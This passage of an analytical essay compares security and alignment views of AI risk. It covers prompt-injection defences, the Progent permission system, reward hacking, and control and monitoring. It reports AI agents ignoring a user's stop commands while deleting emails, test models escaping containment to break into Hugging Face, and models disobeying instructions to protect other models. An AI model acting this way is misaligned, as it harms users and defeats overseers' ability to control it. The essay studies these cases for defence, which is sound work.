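Song and White's 2026 slides recommend four layers of defence, which they credit to Song's own defence principles and to guidance from OWASP, a software security organisation:

1. Treat all outside input as untrusted, and filter it for hidden instructions.
2. Train the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above anything it retrieves.
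3. Check every action against a policy before the agent carries it out.
4. Monitor the agent for unusual behaviour, and keep a way to shut it down.

White contributed the rule that controls must grow in proportion to an agent's autonomy and access.

If the four layers fail independently, their miss rates multiply, as the odds do across the stages of a cyberattack. If each layer misses one attack in five, together they miss only one in 625. But independence is hard to achieve. Gleave warned that some popular monitors read the model's own internal activity, so whatever misleads the model may mislead the monitor too. If all four layers miss the same attacks, one in five still gets through.

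The third layer is the most independent of the model. Song's group has built a system for it called *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), which applies the principle of least privilege by giving a program only the access its task requires. Before seeing any outside material, a language model reads the user's request and writes a policy listing which tools the agent may use and how. Ordinary code then checks each action and blocks anything the policy doesn't allow.

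The agent may need more access as it learns more about the task, so the language model can propose a new policy along the way. An attacker could try to exploit this. Let A(P) be the set of actions that the current policy P allows, and P′ the proposed policy. A logic solver checks whether

> A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't. If so, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise someone has to approve it, or the owner can set a rule in advance. In the shopping example, the policy would let the agent read the shop's reviews, and the code would block the phishing site even if the hidden instruction had completely fooled the model.

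On AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. In these tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every request for more access, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies instead, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of policy changes needed approval.

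These numbers are impressive, but both benchmarks use standard attacks that weren't designed to defeat Progent, so the results are better evidence of how it handles typical attacks than of how it handles the worst case. Progent also assumes that the user is honest, so it doesn't defend against jailbreaks. And it can't stop an attack that stays within the agent's permissions, such as a fake review that persuades the agent to recommend a bad product.

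*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (March 2026) warns that Progent's guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete policies, and that malicious text could lead the system to relax those policies. The second point seems to concern an earlier version of Progent, since the solver now catches any such change. The first still applies, because the solver can't catch a policy that was too generous from the start.

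### What a proof can guarantee

Song and White's long-term goal is to use machine-checked proofs to make systems secure by design. A programmer states in a formal language what a program must do, and a proof checker confirms every step of a proof that the program always does it. One slide contains the claim that "no amount of attack sophistication can overcome a mathematical proof". The slide names neither speaker as its author and refers to Song's group in the third person, so the wording may not be hers.

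The claim is correct in a narrow sense, since an attacker can't make a proved statement false. But the attacker may be able to exploit something the statement leaves out. Suppose someone proves that a sorting program always returns its output in order. A program that discards its input and returns an empty list also meets that requirement. The proof is sound, but the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

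Shi and colleagues prove that an agent's permissions under Progent can never grow without approval. In their AgentDojo experiments, 1% of attacks still succeeded. None of these contradicted the theorem, because it doesn't cover whether the permissions are harmless or whether the user approves only sensible requests.

Proofs about language models have similar gaps. Majumdar and Chavan describe a method called erase-and-check, which certifies that a safety filter will still catch a harmful prompt after an attacker adds a limited amount of text to it. The guarantee holds only if the filter classifies the original prompt as harmful and the added text stays within the limit.

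A full guarantee would need a formal definition of harmless behaviour, and nobody can yet write one for a neural network that answers questions on any subject. One reason is that no rule about the text alone can distinguish phishing emails, Narayanan and Kapoor's example, from honest ones.

AI is making proofs much easier to produce. According to Song and White, the best score for writing proofs on Verina, a benchmark from Song's group, rose from 3.6% to 96.8%. This makes their proposal much more practical for the ordinary software around a model, such as the code that checks permissions, but developers still have to specify what to prove. A developer could prove that the shopping agent never opens a page outside the shop, but nobody knows how to define an honest summary of the reviews precisely enough for a proof checker.

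## How her view compares with alignment researchers' views

Song and researchers who work mainly on alignment agree that an AI system can pass its tests and still fail later. Song worries mostly about outsiders who want the system to misbehave, while alignment researchers worry more about the training process and the goals the system may pick up during it.

The two groups also developed separately. Qi and colleagues point out that an influential 2016 research agenda by Dario Amodei and others treated AI safety mainly as a problem of accidents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists safety and security as separate properties of trustworthy AI. It refers developers to sectors such as transport and healthcare for guidance on safety, and to its own cybersecurity framework for security.

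### Song's own work on alignment

Song has done alignment research as well as security research. She is affiliated with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which studies alignment, and has written alignment papers with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) tested whether language models could predict people's moral judgements. *Representation Engineering* (2023) looked for patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changed the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening them. In 2026 her group reported that AI models sometimes disobeyed instructions in order to protect other models.

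Song also takes the most extreme risks seriously. In her October 2024 policy talk, she said that "many of us have signed" the statement on the risk of extinction from AI, a one-sentence 2023 declaration that reducing this risk should be a global priority.

In that talk, she complained about fragmentation. US states were considering about 600 AI bills and Congress about 120, while researchers disagreed about which risks mattered, when they would arrive and who should deal with them. She mentioned the heated arguments over SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful models. She and other researchers had proposed five priorities: understanding the risks better, making developers more transparent, detecting dangers early, building defences, and restoring trust within the AI community. They also wanted the community to discuss in advance which conditions should trigger which policy responses.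 People who disagree about extinction could still join that discussion, since they would only have to say what evidence should lead to action.

### Attackers as an early warning

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, comes closest to Song's position. In a 2016 essay he argued that alignment and security share most of their problems. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* summarises his two reasons. The first is that an AI system that works in the real world needs code, hardware and rewards that stay stable when adversaries interfere with them. The second is that if advanced AI is going to fail seriously by itself, an attacker will probably cause that failure on purpose first.

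The second reason would make Song's work on attacks useful even to someone who cares only about alignment, because today's jailbreaks would show how future models could fail by accident. It also suggests a method Christiano proposed, in which a "red team" with access to a trained model tries to invent a believable situation where the model would fail disastrously. Developers add the successful attempts to the training data and repeat the process until the red team finds nothing more.

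This is the same find-and-fix loop that Majumdar and Chavan analysed, with the same weakness that testers may miss whole families of failures. A model capable enough to tell invented situations from real ones might also behave well only in the invented ones.

Christiano's prediction also depends on attackers having a reason to look for a model's failures. Criminals want money, data or access, and they gain little from a model that subtly flatters its users or does slightly dishonest research, so perhaps nobody will look for those failures before they matter. Attackers are a useful early warning for some alignment problems, probably the ones that resemble misuse.

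### Optimisation without an attacker

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the habits of computer security apply to AI even if nobody attacks it. He explains why in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist.

The professional describes a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2,400 different inputs. Suppose 10^100 of them make it misbehave. A random input is one of these with probability

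> 10^100 / 10^2,400 = 10^−2,300

Testing a billion random inputs a second would take about 10^2,291 seconds on average to find the first failure, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Someone who understands the program may still find a bad input quickly. Yudkowsky concludes, "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." A search that selects for strange outcomes can reach states that random inputs almost never would, even without malicious intent.

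Like an attacker, a powerful AI system searches through possible actions. If an extreme action scores well on the goal its developers wrote down but would be terrible for people, the system is far more likely than a random process to find it. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* also compares such a system to an attacker. A system smarter than its designers may find ways of pursuing its goal that they didn't foresee, which strains their design much as a clever codebreaker strains a cipher.

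Yudkowsky also asks for more than what Qi and colleagues call the security mindset. He calls imagining attacks and blocking them "ordinary paranoia". An ordinary paranoid tries to make sure attackers can't read the password file by hiding it, then encrypting it, then hiding the key. Someone with the full security mindset stops relying on the file staying secret. They store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that can't be turned back into the original, so reading the file doesn't directly reveal the passwords.

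For AI, he recommends letting a system use only the methods its operators have approved, instead of listing forbidden ones. Once the system has improved by more than a set amount, however quickly, it should pause until someone has checked it. Developers should never run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded, even if they are sure it will fail.

Some of what Song recommends passes this test. Her group's permission system, Progent, works from a list of allowed actions, and proofs can reduce the assumptions needed to trust a piece of software. Yudkowsky would be less satisfied with her four layers of defence. He accepts extra layers as a backup but wants a main defence that holds by itself, and he warns that hiding seven keys in seven places adds little when one flaw exposes all of them. That is a fair ideal, but nobody has such a defence for a language model that reads untrusted text,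 so developers who deploy such models have to rely on layers.

Yudkowsky's camp might answer that developers shouldn't deploy the system. A passage quoted in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* recommends avoiding a superhuman adversary in the first place, a rule with no strong counterpart in computer security. A bank can't choose whether thieves exist, but AI developers have some choice about whether to build a system that would work against them, and most alignment research is an attempt to use that choice well.

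### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, rejects the comparison with security. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Pope argues that machine learning is too strange for intuitions from other fields to be reliable. For example, engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance, or add together the changes from several rounds of training to get a model that is good at several tasks. Similar changes to a cryptographic protocol would usually break it.

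Pope's more important argument is that a training algorithm, unlike an attacker, doesn't adapt to get around a safety technique. A security product that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers change their methods. But an alignment technique that gives a model good values 99% of the time would keep doing so, and he therefore thinks it would be very close to a full solution.

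He agrees with Song that today's attackers are users, since ChatGPT "isn't trying to jailbreak itself". But he denies that good values require perfect robustness. He argues that torture or starvation could make almost any decent person act badly, and that this doesn't make everyone wicked. He instead judges people and AI systems by whether they try to avoid situations that would corrupt them.

This is a good reason not to treat every jailbreak as proof of bad values, but it offers less reassurance about what a jailbroken system will do. Pressure on one person affects that person's behaviour, whereas an attack that works on a model works on many copies of it at once. A disposition to avoid manipulation also helps only if the system can recognise manipulation, and the shopping agent that follows instructions planted in a product review has failed to recognise it.

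The 99% figure also depends on the stakes. If developers trained 100 powerful models with Pope's technique, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one model with bad values would be

> 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If a weak model had bad values, developers could find it and retrain it. They might not be able to do this with a model that can hide its values or resist correction. Pope accepts that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but says this possibility doesn't make instilling values adversarial today. However, the choice of training data and objective affects whether such an adversary appears, so developers need to ask what could go wrong before they train the model.

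### When a model trains against its judge

Training can also behave like an attacker without any intelligence behind it. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Adam Gleave of FAR.AI points out that most alignment methods use one model to help train or check another. In training from human feedback, for example, a reward model learns to predict which answers people would prefer, and the main model learns to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model has flaws, the training process rewards the main model for exploiting them.

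If 1 answer in 10,000 wrongly gets the top score from the reward model, someone who generates 10 independent answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will end up with a bad answer about 0.1% of the time. With 50,000 answers, the chance rises to 99.3%, the same as for the blind attacker who sent 50,000 random prompts. Nobody in this example wants a bad answer, but selecting the highest score from so many answers makes a rare error nearly certain. This is why Gleave suggests limiting how strongly training optimizes against the reward model.

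Gleave argues against relying on better models to stop having such flaws, and his main evidence comes from Go. His team trained an opponent against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. A later attack still won 76% of its games when KataGo examined 10 million positions, though KataGo needed only about 2,000 to play at a strongly superhuman level. Go programs train specifically to withstand opponents, so one would expect them to be harder to exploit than most systems.

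In 2023 Gleave gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transformed society, 45% that they would solve it afterwards, and 35% that they never would. By "solve" he meant only that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. He has since become more optimistic about stopping models from giving lengthy help with harmful projects, because an attacker has to keep the model cooperating for thousands of words. That optimism doesn't transfer easily to reward models, because an attack on one needs only a single wrong score.

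The best reply came from a commenter on Gleave's essay, who argued that a reward model only has to be right about the answers the main model currently gives, and that people can keep correcting it as those answers change. Weak robustness would then mean that training needs more human feedback, and larger models seemed to learn more from the same amount of feedback. Gleave agreed that human correction makes the method fail more gradually, but wrote that the amount of feedback needed could grow enormously if people had to correct most flaws one by one. He also doubted that people could supply enough feedback for tasks where the model is meant to outperform them. The commenter's argument seems right for models whose answers people can judge, but much weaker for the superhuman systems that most concern alignment researchers.

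Gleave's priorities are nearly the reverse of Song's. She wants the deployed system to withstand outsiders, but he wrote that a well-aligned system that outsiders could exploit "would not necessarily pose a danger". He worried more about flaws in the helper models, because those can leave the main system misaligned. He also warned against treating "safety" and "adversarial robustness" as the same thing. Song would still recognise his preferred remedy, which is to design the alignment method so that it works even when one model in it fails. He compared this to limiting the privileges of programs.

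### The AI's own motives

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from advanced AI, sees the central danger in what an AI system might be motivated to do. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) divides the problem into two claims, that superintelligent AI agents might become able to disempower humanity permanently and that they might be motivated to do it. He asks people who doubt the first claim to suppose it is true and consider the second separately. Everyone would then be relying on the AI systems to choose not to take over.

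Carlsmith's problem can arise without an attacker. A system could resist every jailbreak and prompt injection ever devised and still pursue the wrong goals, and its resistance to outside influence might even make it harder to correct. Meeting Song's standard is therefore not enough to solve this problem, though her argument doesn't require her to claim that it is.

Good motives aren't enough to protect an agent from the attackers Song is concerned about. If an attacker can give the agent a new goal with a prompt injection, its original motives offer limited protection. Developers need to know both what goals a system has and how easily someone else can change them.

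Carlsmith concentrates on motives in his talk, but he also treats limiting what AI systems can do and monitoring what they choose as technical parts of the problem. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the essay behind the talk, he expects that developers could use instruction-following AI systems to search the instructions they write for dangerous gaps, which is a form of adversarial testing.

### Two failures with no attacker

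Song and White open their 2026 slides with an accident from that February. Summer Yue, who leads alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, had asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It began deleting them anyway and continued despite her messages telling it to stop, until she ran to the computer and shut it down. By her account, her inbox was so large that the software had condensed the agent's record of the conversation to save space, and the instruction to wait was lost.

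Under Song's definitions, this was a safety failure but not a security failure. Her argument about attackers explains why the same weakness could be dangerous, since someone might deliberately send enough long emails to push an instruction out of an agent's memory, but it doesn't explain the accident. Carlsmith's question about motives doesn't explain much here either, because nothing in Yue's account suggests that the agent had any goal other than tidying the inbox.

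Yudkowsky's advice fits Yue's case best. In 2017 he warned developers not to rely on an operator watching the system and pressing a button in time, and told them to make the system wait for a "Yes". Yue had asked for that, but only in words, and the software didn't enforce it.

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by models that OpenAI was testing is harder to classify. For Hugging Face, it was a security failure in Song's sense because outsiders broke in, even though they were AI agents. For OpenAI, the danger came from the system it was testing, which Song and White's slides don't list as an attacker. Nobody had jailbroken the models, so better resistance to jailbreaks wouldn't have helped.

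Yudkowsky could describe the test as a search that would hurt people if it succeeded, with only the test environment's containment to prevent that. This is reasonable, but the implied advice against running such a search is hard to follow, because developers can't measure whether a model can write working attacks without asking it to try. Carlsmith's approach raises a question that Song's leaves out, which is why the models treated breaking into another company as acceptable. Better training about limits might fix the problem if they were single-mindedly pursuing the assigned task, but it would be much more serious if they wanted wider access for its own sake.

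Limits on access can prevent harm even when nobody knows why an AI system is misbehaving. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) relies on training as a first line of defence and adds monitoring and access control because these "can mitigate harm even if the model is misaligned". If ordinary code had stopped Yue's agent from deleting anything without approval, her emails would have been safe whether the agent had forgotten an instruction, followed a planted one or decided to disobey.

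The Hugging Face case shows the weakness of this remedy, because the test environment was itself a limit on access and the models found a flaw in it. A barrier has to withstand the most capable system it contains, so its builders should include that system among the possible attackers in their threat model. Including it goes beyond Song's definition of security, which concerns outsiders, but follows her method. Tight restrictions also make an agent less useful. If an agent has to ask before every deletion, someone clearing out thousands of old emails may do almost as much work as they would without it, or start approving requests without reading them.
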